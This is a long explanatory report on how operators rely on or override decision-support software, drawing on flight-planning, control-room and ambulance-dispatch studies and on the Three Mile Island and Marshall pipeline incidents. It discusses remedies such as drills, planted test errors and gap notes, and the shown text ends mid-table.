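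Clare also tried to motivate participants with a chart that compared their progress with that of earlier users. Half saw the average of a strong group and half saw the average of a weak one. Of those compared with the strong group, 79 percent wrote about pressure or frustration, and their confidence was 30 percent lower, but they searched no more ground. A utility that shows its operators an ambitious target during a storm may get the same result.

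Briefing operators on the scheduler's particular faults seems more promising than general praise or criticism. Operators who are told that it doesn't account for road closures reported by radio know what to check, while those told only that it makes poor decisions might doubt every list equally. Clare did not compare the two kinds of briefing.

### How a poor plan shown early changed pilots' choices

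Experienced people can also make mistakes after seeing a machine's plan. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to replan four flights around bad weather. Ten could only draw their own routes, for which the software calculated fuel and arrival times. Ten could also ask the software for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the software also showed them a suggested route as soon as each problem began.

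On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software suggested a poor route for avoiding all turbulence and rain. It treated the weather forecast as certain and routed the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged.

| What the pilots could do | Chose the poor route | Worked out clearly different routes in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Draw their own route | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
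| Also request a route | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Saw a suggested route automatically | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Nine of the pilots who were automatically shown the software's suggestion worked out alternatives rather than accepting it blindly. Several considered a safer route to the west but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence near the end. They then chose the software's route without examining the danger from the storms around it. One of them later told the researchers that the western route was better than the one he had chosen.

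With ten pilots per group, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance. The first flight provides stronger evidence that a suggestion narrows the search. Of the ten pilots who were automatically shown a route, nine chose the software's route, as did nine of the ten who could request one, but only two of the ten who drew their own. Four of the ten who drew routes tried both sides of the storm, while none of the other 20 did.

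Most pilots who drew a route on the first flight stayed farther from the storm. To choose each point along the way, they had to zoom in on the map, where they could see how close the shortest route came to the storm. The others usually judged the finished route on a map of the whole country. For this reason, Layton and colleagues regard "overreliance" as a shallow explanation. The screen's design influenced what the pilots looked at, and therefore which dangers they considered.

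Pilots who drew their own routes sometimes chose worse ones. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots in that group went south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took 8 minutes longer than going north. None of the pilots who were automatically shown the suggested northern route went south. On the third flight, one pilot in the drawing group went around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the better western route required. Without a suggestion, the pilots were less exposed to the software's mistake but missed good routes it would have found.

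### Control-room experiments with AI advice

More recent experiments used a simulated chemical plant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested 47 graduate students in chemical engineering. About half had an AI system that recommended procedures and exact control settings. Each student handled three equipment failures lasting 15 to 18 minutes, and the last one set off a flood of alarms.

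Students with AI advice reacted faster, made more accurate adjustments, had fewer alarms and reported less workload. The researchers give these results as scaled scores, which do not show how many seconds the advice saved. The consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups, so faster responses did not clearly lead to better outcomes.

The students with AI advice also knew less about what was happening in the plant and what would happen next (lower situational awareness). The study's abstract and conclusion describe an increase in awareness, but its detailed results and discussion report a decrease. Eye tracking fits the decrease, since students with advice looked more at the advice and less at the written procedures.

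The AI's advice helped least in the most difficult situation, the alarm flood. Students with AI support were less accurate and reported more workload during the flood than in the simpler failure before it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that people could no longer follow the recommendations precisely. A utility should therefore test its scheduler's screen with a hundred waiting tickets as well as with ten.

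The AI's recommendations were close to ideal, so the experiment could not measure how often the students would have accepted bad advice. It suggests how automation bias could develop, though, because people who know less about the plant are less able to recognize a wrong recommendation.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, looked for signs of mental effort in 41 people, mostly master's students, on the same simulator. Pupils usually widen when people think hard. With AI support, participants' pupils were 5 to 9 percent smaller on average, depending on the scenario, while pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Smaller pupils suggest less effort, but pupil size alone cannot show whether operators are using the spare attention to watch the plant or have stopped thinking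 about it.

The two studies share a simulator and several researchers, so they don't independently confirm each other. Their participants were students, so the results don't show whether experienced operators would spot bad advice more easily than students or be quicker to reject good advice that conflicts with their habits.

### What operators forget when the software does the work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can take away the skills people need when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over in unusual situations. But people keep skills by using them, so an operator who has only watched for months is out of practice when something goes wrong and the work is hardest.

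Even motivated people also struggle to pay close attention for long to a screen where almost nothing happens. An operator who takes over in an emergency therefore starts without a clear picture of the situation and has to build one while the emergency continues. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in modern chemical plants, where operators become disengaged during long periods of monitoring and are suddenly needed when an alarm goes off.

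Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated system often know how to do the job by hand because they used to do it, but the next generation never learned. A utility may think its fallback works because its senior dispatchers can still send out crews without software, and discover only after those dispatchers retire that their replacements can't.

Operators get less practice at handling failures as the scheduler becomes more reliable. If it fails only once in five years, many operators will face their first failure during a major storm. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

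The size of the loss is uncertain, partly because researchers seldom measure it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people, and only 51 dealt with how people's decisions change as they keep using the software. Wang and Baiocchi propose comparing people who have used a tool and then lose it with people who never had it. A utility that still has some dispatchers who have not used the scheduler could do this in an exercise, if it compares people with similar experience.

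### How much time a remedy may take

A remedy that adds time to every proposed schedule has to save more time than it adds. Suppose 10 percent of proposals are wrong and each correction saves 30 minutes. If a remedy helps an operator catch 10 more of every 100 wrong proposals, it saves an average of 0.1 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, per proposal. It is worthwhile only if it adds less than 18 seconds per proposal on average and does not lead the operator to wrongly change more correct proposals. If 5 percent of proposals are wrong, the limit is 9 seconds.

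Experiments have not measured most of these costs, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Time added during an emergency | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Show what the scheduler left out | A few seconds per list | A long list of gaps makes every plan look doubtful |
| Ask for the operator's view first | 5 to 10 seconds for one question, minutes for a full plan | Operators defend their own first idea |
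| Explain the list | A few seconds to read, longer to check | A convincing explanation makes a wrong list look right |
| Plant errors | None if the tests take place in quiet periods | Operators lose trust in a good scheduler |
| Hold drills without the scheduler | None, but it takes staff hours beforehand | Operators become too willing to switch it off |
| Block unsafe options | Probably none, unless the block is wrong | The software blocks the right action, or the operator feels less responsible |

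### Showing gaps and asking first

The easiest remedy is probably to show operators what the scheduler did not take into account. A note beside the list could say "Crew 7's position is 40 minutes old" or "repair times assume wind damage, not ice." This addresses the problem on the third flight, where nothing in the suggestion indicated that the forecast was uncertain. The note should include only gaps that could change the order of the jobs, because operators will stop reading a warning that appears on every list.

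Such notes also help operators decide where to spend their time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the AI's typical weaknesses and checking borderline cases. But the software can't warn about factors its designers never considered, so operators also need to consider what they know that isn't on the screen.

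Asking for the operator's own view first is slower but may expose such a factor. Having the operator make a full plan takes too long in most emergencies, as the slow manual assignment in the Lego experiment suggests. A single question, such as "Which job can't wait?", is more realistic. If the answer matches the top of the list, the operator can move on; otherwise, the software can highlight the difference. A 10-second question on every fifth list adds an average of 2 seconds per list.

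The pilots' results only indirectly support this remedy. Pilots who drew their own routes never saw a suggested one, so the experiment did not test what people do when they answer first and then compare. They might catch more errors, or they might stick to their first answer.

### Explanations that an operator can check

The evidence that explanations help is mixed. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, students who found the AI's advice easier to understand also tended to have better situational awareness, but more capable students may have been better at both. In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations had no significant benefit on average.

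Explanations may work better against algorithm aversion than against automation bias. Participants in Clare's experiment lost trust when the scheduler left a task unassigned or sent a vehicle on an unexpected path without showing why. A short reason, such as "Crew 7 skips the nearest job because it has no bucket truck," could prevent a needless edit. The operator can also check whether that reason still holds, since the crew may have picked up a truck an hour ago. A general claim such as "This is the most efficient plan" offers nothing to check and is more likely to encourage approval without thought.

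### Planted errors and drills without the scheduler

Mixing a few deliberately wrong schedules with the real ones keeps errors from becoming so rare that operators stop looking for them, and it measures how many they catch. Airport security does something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags.

The measurement is rough unless there are many tests. If an operator catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the operator's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 percent. At a minute each, the tests take 20 minutes of the operator's time over a season. The software has to stop every planted list before it reaches a crew, and the company should suspend the tests during real emergencies.

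A control room that plants only lists with errors could train its operators to distrust every list. It should also plant correct lists that look strange, such as one that sends a crew past a nearby job for a good reason. Operators who approve the wrong lists may have automation bias, and those who rewrite the strange but correct ones may have algorithm aversion. The control room must tell operators afterward which lists were planted, partly so that they don't blame the scheduler for the planted errors. New operators should first see how the scheduler normally performs, because early errors can do lasting damage to their trust in it.

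Drills without the scheduler address the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the system by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. A two-hour drill every three months would take each operator 8 hours a year. Some drills should start in the middle of a simulated storm, with half of the crews already on the road and an outdated list on the screen, because a real failure may well happen at such a time. The operator then has to find out where everyone is before assigning more jobs.

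The experiments described here did not test either remedy, so the case for them rests on reasoning. Drills don't slow down a real response, and they are useful even if they don't reduce automation bias.

### Blocking unsafe options

Software can also block actions that it classifies as unsafe. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the person in charge. It asked 274 online participants to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the participant's group, the software left all six actions available or grayed out all but four, two or one as unsafe.

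Participants with a single option decided faster and more accurately than everyone else. They also felt less responsible when the drone crashed, felt less knowledgeable about the situation and had a weaker sense of having caused the result. Speed, accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six options.

Removing some of the bad options therefore preserved participants' sense of responsibility but did not measurably improve their decisions. Performance improved only when participants had no real choice left, so it is unclear what they were adding. The software in the experiment never blocked the correct action when there was one. Software in a real control room sometimes would, and the operator would need a way to override it.

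An ordinary approval screen resembles the single-option condition. If it shows one task list with a "yes" button, and the operator has no time to build another list, rejecting the first only leaves the crews waiting. In the drone experiment, participants rejected all the options in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing so could not solve the problem. Faas and colleagues conclude that such a pseudo-choice does not provide effective oversight. A company that wants the operator to take real responsibility should offer a second workable list or a quick way to change the first.

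Blocking makes the most sense for a few actions that are almost never right, such as reconnecting a line while the records show a crew working on it. The operator loses no useful choice if the records are correct. But if the crew has left and forgotten to sign off, the block keeps customers waiting until someone reaches the crew by phone and confirms the line is clear.

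## What happened when ambulance dispatchers overrode software or received its alerts

Most experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion use simulators. Ambulance services have also studied software on real emergency calls handled by trained staff. These studies are few, but two are randomized trials of software in live use.

### From the call to the ambulance

An emergency call usually leads to an ambulance in five steps:

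1. A call-taker asks what happened and what condition the patient is in.
2. The answers determine the call's priority.
3. The local service's rules turn the priority into a type of response, such as one ambulance at normal speed, or an ambulance and a doctor with sirens.
4. A dispatcher chooses the vehicle.
5. The crew drives to the patient. If the patient's heart has stopped, someone stays on the phone and tells the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

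In many centers one person does several of these jobs, and studies often use "dispatcher" for all of them.

Software can recommend a priority in step 2 or a vehicle in step 4. The priority depends on a caller's description of the patient, which may be wrong or incomplete. The choice of vehicle depends on vehicle positions, driving times and the calls that may come next, which a computer can compare quickly. Dispatchers who are poor at choosing vehicles may still be good at setting priorities, and vice versa.

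Many services in Europe and North America set priorities with the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a fixed set of questions and rules. At the English ambulance service studied in *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, the screen first prompts the call-taker to ask what happened, whether the patient is conscious and whether the patient is breathing. If the last two answers are no, the call gets a cardiac arrest code and the fastest response. Levels run from A for minor problems to E for an immediate threat to life, according to Azizisearch's *Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System*. Each local service decides which vehicles to send for each code, as IAED Journal's *Does the MPDS Over Triage* explains.

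### When London dispatchers raised a call's priority

A dispatcher who hears panic in a caller's voice may give the call a higher priority than the software recommends. *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability* (Clawson, Olola and colleagues, 2007) used a year of London Ambulance Service records to check whether such overrides identified sicker patients.

The researchers compared calls that the software had placed at level C (Charlie) and dispatchers had left there with calls that dispatchers had raised from Charlie to level D (Delta). They also compared Delta calls with calls that dispatchers had raised to level E (Echo). If the dispatchers had noticed something that the questions missed, the patients in the raised calls should have been sicker.

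The study measured sickness by whether the patient was in cardiac arrest and, separately, by whether the paramedics judged the patient ill enough to need blue lights on the drive to the hospital. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a higher value means that the raised calls were more often serious.

| Calls compared | Cardiac arrest (95% range) | Blue-light transport (95% range) |
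|---|---|---|
| Raised to Delta, against accepted Charlie | 0 (0 to 41.14) | 0.89 (0.34 to 2.33) |
| Raised to Echo, against Delta | 0 (0 to 70.05) | 1.17 (0 to 7.12) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Clawson and colleagues concluded that the results contradict the belief that dispatchers can accurately sense when a patient needs more than the software recommends.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The zeros mean that none of the raised calls turned out to be a cardiac arrest, but arrests were so rare that the odds could still have been 41 times higher among calls raised to Delta. The blue-light result is more informative. If 10 in 100 accepted Charlie calls ended in blue-light transport, the range for raised calls would be about 4 to 21 in 100, so the overrides could have been useless or found twice as many seriously ill patients.

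Some good overrides may also have looked unnecessary, because a patient whom paramedics reached and treated sooner may no longer have needed blue lights. The study did not examine calls whose priority dispatchers lowered, or measure how long other patients waited because an ambulance was on a needlessly urgent run.

Clawson had a stake in the results because Clawson developed MPDS in the 1970s and is listed in the study as affiliated with the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintains the system's protocols. This does not make the results wrong, but it is a reason to repeat the study independently, with more overrides. The study shows that a service should not assume its dispatchers' upgrades identify sicker patients, but it gives no good reason to forbid upgrades.

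### Software that listened for cardiac arrest

Dispatchers have very little time to respond to a cardiac arrest. Every minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, an analysis of software that Copenhagen's emergency service tested. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the city's emergency calls involve a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers recognize about three-quarters of those.

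The Copenhagen software transcribes the call and estimates, second by second, the chance that the patient is in cardiac arrest. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) describes its first test, on recordings of all 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 were arrests suitable for analysis. The results are in *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* from ILCOR, the international committee that reviews resuscitation research.

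| Measure on the 2014 recordings | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrests recognized (sensitivity) | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 20.9% | 33.0% |

The software would have recognized about 106 more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and recognized them sooner. It would also have raised roughly 1,600 more false alarms, or about 15 for every additional arrest it recognized. The test used recordings, so it could not show how dispatchers would respond to the alerts.

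#### The randomized trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran the same software on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Each time the software flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

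The trial randomized 5,242 calls. Most were false alarms, and the researchers also excluded some real cardiac arrests, such as those in which someone had started CPR before calling. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| Result | Dispatcher saw the alert | Software hid the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
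| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 2 percentage points in the recognition rate to a rise of about 7, so the alerts may have helped a little, but they did not make recognition faster.

#### Why a better detector did not make a better team

The alerts had little room to help in the trial because the software mostly raised them for arrests that dispatchers were about to recognize anyway. Across all the calls that the software processed, dispatchers recognized 77.5 percent of arrests and the software recognized 85.0 percent. But only calls with an alert could enter the trial, and dispatchers recognized 90.5 percent of the arrests in those calls without seeing the alert. The researchers had planned for an improvement of 10 percentage points, which would have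 required dispatchers to recognize more than 100 percent of arrests.

Even so, alerts could have saved time, because the software detected a possible arrest about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognized it. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognized the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, while those who did not see it took 22 seconds after it would have appeared. The alert therefore sped up recognition by about 2 seconds, if at all. Dispatchers who saw it seem to have kept asking questions until they were convinced themselves.

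That may have been sensible, because 82 percent of the alerts dispatchers saw were false. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have increased the number of ambulances traveling with lights and sirens by 2.7 percent. A service might accept that increase to save lives, but a dispatcher who hesitates over such an alert is not necessarily showing algorithm aversion.

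An alert raised the estimated chance of a cardiac arrest from less than 1 percent to about 18 percent, which is too low to prove an arrest but high enough to justify another question about breathing. The trial's instructions only let dispatchers ignore the alert or send everything. An alert could instead prompt the dispatcher to ask a specific question, which would take a few seconds and send no vehicles. Nobody has tested whether that would work better.

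Blomberg and colleagues suggest other remedies: more training, more confidence in the software and fewer false alerts. These are reasonable, but the trial did not vary any of them or ask dispatchers why they had ignored an alert. It shows only that these alerts, with this amount of training, did not measurably improve recognition. Another possible cause of this result is that the software gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes, but the trial cannot show whether reasons would have helped.

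Software and dispatchers tend to miss the same calls, because both depend on what the caller says. Many patients in cardiac arrest gasp, and callers often describe this as breathing. According to ILCOR, among the arrests the Copenhagen software missed, 28 percent of callers had reported normal breathing, 31 percent had described a different condition, and 23 percent of calls involved a language barrier.

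A Swedish study of recorded calls, also summarized by ILCOR, covered 851 arrests. Dispatchers and software both recognized 677, software alone recognized 52, and dispatchers alone recognized 38. A team that caught every arrest either one recognized would have reached 90 percent, compared with the dispatchers' 84 percent. Recognizing the remaining 10 percent would require better information from the caller or the scene.

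### After the dispatcher recognizes the arrest

In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers recognized 600 of the 654 arrests but started CPR instructions in only 414. Only 25 callers in the whole trial were unable to reach the patient, so lack of access explains few of the 186 recognized arrests without instructions. Giving instructions in more of these cases could help more patients than recognizing the 54 missed arrests.

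UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, a newer, open-source AI system that gives bystanders CPR instructions. Its designers drew on dispatchers' training materials. In a study published in 2026, researchers compared its instructions with those that dispatchers had given in 12 recorded emergency calls.

| Checklist | ChatCPR | Dispatchers |
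|---|---|---|
| Basic steps, such as where and how fast to press | 100% | 85% |
| Advanced steps, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions | 99% | 63% |

General-purpose AI models had done less well in earlier simulated emergencies, averaging 90 percent on the basic steps and 70 percent on the advanced ones. The researchers built ChatCPR to fill the gaps they had found.

A test on recorded calls can show that software gives complete and correct instructions where dispatchers left steps out. This is useful because a busy dispatcher may forget to say how deep to press. But the callers were responding to a dispatcher, so the test can't show how they would have responded to ChatCPR. More complete instructions could also take longer to give, and they help only if a frightened caller can hear and follow them. A live trial would need to measure the time to the first compression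 and the quality of the compressions.

The 12 recordings also came from calls in which dispatchers had already recognized the arrest and coached the caller, so they do not show whether ChatCPR could recognize arrests or would close Copenhagen's gap between recognition and instruction. The researchers call for careful testing in real conditions. *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor*, from the Safar Center, the co-authors' research center in Pittsburgh, also describes such tools as support for dispatchers, not replacements. The software could plausibly show the next instruction on the dispatcher's screen, and the dispatcher could adapt it to what the caller is doing.

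Dispatchers in the Copenhagen region can also alert volunteers near the patient, effectively working in approval mode. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reports that dispatchers did so in only 57 percent of eligible cases, and that the service has since made changes to improve consistency. Software could send the alert automatically once a dispatcher has recorded a suspected cardiac arrest.

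It is less clear how many lives that would save. HeartRunner, a randomized trial of volunteer responders, found more bystander CPR and defibrillation but no significant improvement in 30-day survival, according to the European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026).

### Choosing which patient gets the next ambulance

The clearest success for software in live dispatch comes from decisions about which patient to send an ambulance to first when several are waiting and only one ambulance is free. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested software for this choice in two Swedish regions, Uppsala and Västmanland, between 2021 and 2024.

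The patients were all adults who, in a nurse's judgment, needed an ambulance but not urgently. The software estimated each patient's risk from the nurse's notes, the answers to standard questions, and details such as age. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk. Whether or not it did, the dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses and could send the ambulance to anyone.

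The researchers later used the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse and temperature, to check which patient had been sickest. They counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or if the scores were tied.

| Way of choosing | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the software's advice | 62.5% |
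| Dispatchers with the advice | 68.3% |
| Always following the advice (estimate) | 72.2% |

The advice improved the dispatchers' choices by almost 6 percentage points. It also seems to have saved time. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

Dispatchers followed the advice in 80.9 percent of the 660 cases in which they saw it and overrode it in the other 126 or so. Some overrides were probably right, but if dispatchers had followed the advice every time, about 26 more ambulances would have gone to the sickest patient.

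These overrides were less likely to be useful than those in ordinary work, because the researchers had told dispatchers to leave out any case in which location or conditions at the scene would affect the decision, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. In those cases, a dispatcher is most likely to know something the software does not. The trial therefore supports limiting overrides when the only question is which patient sounds sicker, but it provides little evidence about overrides based on information the software lacks.

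The software also showed how confident it was. Its first choice was correct 78.5 percent of the time when confidence was high and 67.4 percent when it was low, yet dispatchers followed that choice about equally often. If the software had decided the high-confidence cases and dispatchers the rest, 71.8 percent of choices would have been correct, nearly as many as if dispatchers had always followed the software. A service that wants to keep human judgment could therefore focus it on low-confidence cases without losing much accuracy.

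The main result is fragile. The trial stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because the results had to go into a doctoral thesis. The p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Spangler and colleagues report that using a different random seed to fill in missing vital signs could push it above. Some dispatchers may also have repeated a comparison when the software withheld its advice, which would have compromised the randomization. The trial did not show that patients recovered better, though sending the ambulance to the sicker patient should help.

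#### Why Uppsala's dispatchers used the advice

Spangler and colleagues attribute Copenhagen's disappointing result to dispatchers who did not comply, but dispatchers in the two trials also faced different decisions. In the Swedish trial, they were choosing which waiting patient to send an ambulance to, so following the advice required no extra ambulance. In Copenhagen, following a false alert meant sending an ambulance and a doctor to someone who did not need them. The Swedish dispatchers also requested the comparison when they were ready to use it, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared in the middle of a conversation.

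For power companies, this suggests that advice on which job to do first may be easier to use than alarms. During a storm, an operator with one free crew and three waiting jobs has to choose a job anyway. An alarm about a possible dangerous fault requires a special response, and operators will learn to doubt such alarms if four out of five are false.

### Choosing the vehicle

In many computer models of ambulance services, the dispatcher always sends the nearest free ambulance. In *Formalization and Improvement of Ambulance Dispatching in Brabant-Zuidoost*, Theeuwes, van Houtum and colleagues checked this assumption against more than 5,000 decisions in a Dutch region. They fitted a decision tree, which predicts a choice through a series of yes-or-no questions, to the information dispatchers had at the time.

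The nearest-ambulance rule predicted most of the dispatchers' choices when plenty of ambulances were free. When few were free, dispatchers often chose a different ambulance, and the fitted model predicted their choices much better than the rule did. The researchers simplified the model into a rule that adds a penalty to an ambulance's driving time if, for example, its shift is about to end or it belongs to another region.

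This method records the dispatchers' knowledge, but it copies their mistakes too. A model can predict that a dispatcher will avoid an ambulance near the end of its shift without showing that this helps patients. The researchers therefore used the model as a baseline and simulated changes to it. Two of the changes improved the results:

- **Redispatching.** An ambulance on its way to a less urgent patient can turn to a more urgent one.
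- **Reevaluating.** When an ambulance finishes a job, the software checks whether it could reach a waiting patient sooner than the one already on its way.

Suppose an ambulance sets out for a patient 14 minutes away. Three minutes later, another crew finishes a job 5 minutes from the same patient. Sending the second crew gets help there 8 minutes after the first dispatch instead of 14. A dispatcher who is taking another call could easily miss that chance, but software can check for it every time an ambulance becomes free.

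Together, the two changes raised the share of highly urgent calls that an ambulance reached on time by 0.77 percentage points, the same effect as adding more than seven eight-hour shifts a week. The Dutch target is to reach 95 percent of such calls within 15 minutes, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *SLF Thesis Award for smarter control of ambulances* (2019). If a region reached 93 percent on time, a gain of 0.77 points would remove about one late arrival in nine.

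*Optimal ambulance dispatching*, a separate simulation of a Dutch region, also found a benefit in not always sending the nearest ambulance. Its method cut the share of late arrivals by 13 percent. The two results are not directly comparable because one study's baseline was dispatchers' actual habits and the other's was the nearest-ambulance rule, which dispatchers do not always follow.

Neither simulation tested people working with the software. In a real control room, a dispatcher would have to notice a proposed switch, judge it and tell both crews, which could use up some of the time saved. Redispatching also carries the risk that the less urgent patient may be sicker than the call suggested, as in the earlier example of the recalled ambulance. Reevaluating is easier to automate because the first ambulance can keep driving until the second crew confirms it is on its way.

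### AI in live dispatch in 2025 and 2026

There are few randomized trials of AI in ambulance dispatch. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, and only two, the Copenhagen and Swedish trials, were randomized. On a standard checklist for bias, they rated the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns and the Swedish trial as at high risk. Eleven of the other studies developed a prediction model, but none tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

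Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 percent of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure includes centers that are only considering it. Respondents wanted to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, where a mistake usually does less harm than missing a cardiac arrest.

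Seattle's fire department used AI to analyze medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A 2019 memo had warned that callers' accents, disabilities or race could bias such software, but the department did not address the warning before it began using the software on live calls in 2023, as EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports. Experts have called on the department to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation.

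Some of the cardiac arrests missed in Copenhagen involved language barriers, which makes the warning about accents plausible. An evaluation should also examine calls without an alert, because dispatchers may take the lack of an alert as reassurance and stop asking questions too soon. The Copenhagen trial could not detect this form of automation bias because it included only calls with an alert. A trial that switched the software on and off for whole shifts could count every arrest, including those the software missed, and compare the results for callers who speak different languages.

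## What happened in power, pipeline and nuclear control rooms

Grid collapses, pipeline spills and reactor accidents are too rare for the randomized trials that ambulance services can run across thousands of similar calls, so most of the evidence about them comes from investigations of single events. At Three Mile Island and at Marshall, Michigan, operators made an emergency worse by overruling automatic equipment or explaining away its alarms. In Texas, operators probably saved the grid by cutting power to millions of people. In Spain, the grid collapsed within 90 seconds, before its operators could do much.

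These operators adjusted pumps, switched equipment and ordered power cuts, rather than editing a task list. The Texas case comes closest to scheduling, because somebody had to choose which customers to disconnect.

### Three Mile Island: cutting back the emergency cooling

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in its cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

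The automatic equipment responded correctly to the leak. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started and forced 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. Less than three minutes later, the operators cut this to under 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the reactor core would have escaped damage if they had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open. Instead, much of the core was without water for long periods and suffered severe damage.

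Two instruments misled the operators. A light on the control panel went out when the valve lost the electric power that held it open, and they took this to mean the valve had closed. The other instrument measured the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. A high level there normally means the whole system is full. But the stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing water.

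The operators' training made the mistake more likely. They had learned to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, or "going solid," because without a cushion of steam, swings in pressure can damage the system. Cutting the flow was the right response to the problem they thought they had. The Commission also criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for concentrating on large pipe breaks, which look different from a small leak.

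In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, or 320 a minute. The pumps' original flow would have more than replaced that, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of it. The comparison is approximate because the leak would have been somewhat faster at a higher pressure. A display of how much water was entering and leaving the system might have exposed the problem within minutes.

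The operators finally stopped the leak by closing a backup valve. One of them later recalled that a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift had suggested it. But more people did not always help. The Commission found that the plant's managers and engineers also had trouble working out what was happening.

After the accident, U.S. regulators required plants to meet certain conditions, such as water temperatures well below boiling, before operators could reduce emergency cooling. Operators could still intervene, but a single reassuring gauge reading no longer justified doing so.

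### Marshall: pumping oil into a broken pipe

At 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010, a 30-inch oil pipeline broke in a wetland at Marshall (NTSB, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release*, 2012). Enbridge, the Canadian company that owned the pipeline, ran it from a control room in Edmonton, where staff were finishing a planned shutdown. They attributed the resulting alarms to column separation, a gap of vapor that forms when pipeline pressure drops.

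This misdiagnosis was particularly dangerous because operators fix column separation by pumping in more oil, which collapses the vapor and restores the pressure. If the pipe is broken, the added oil spills out.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 25, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe broke. The Marshall pump station shut itself down within minutes. |
| 9:25 p.m. | Residents began calling 911 about a smell, but nobody called Enbridge's control room. |
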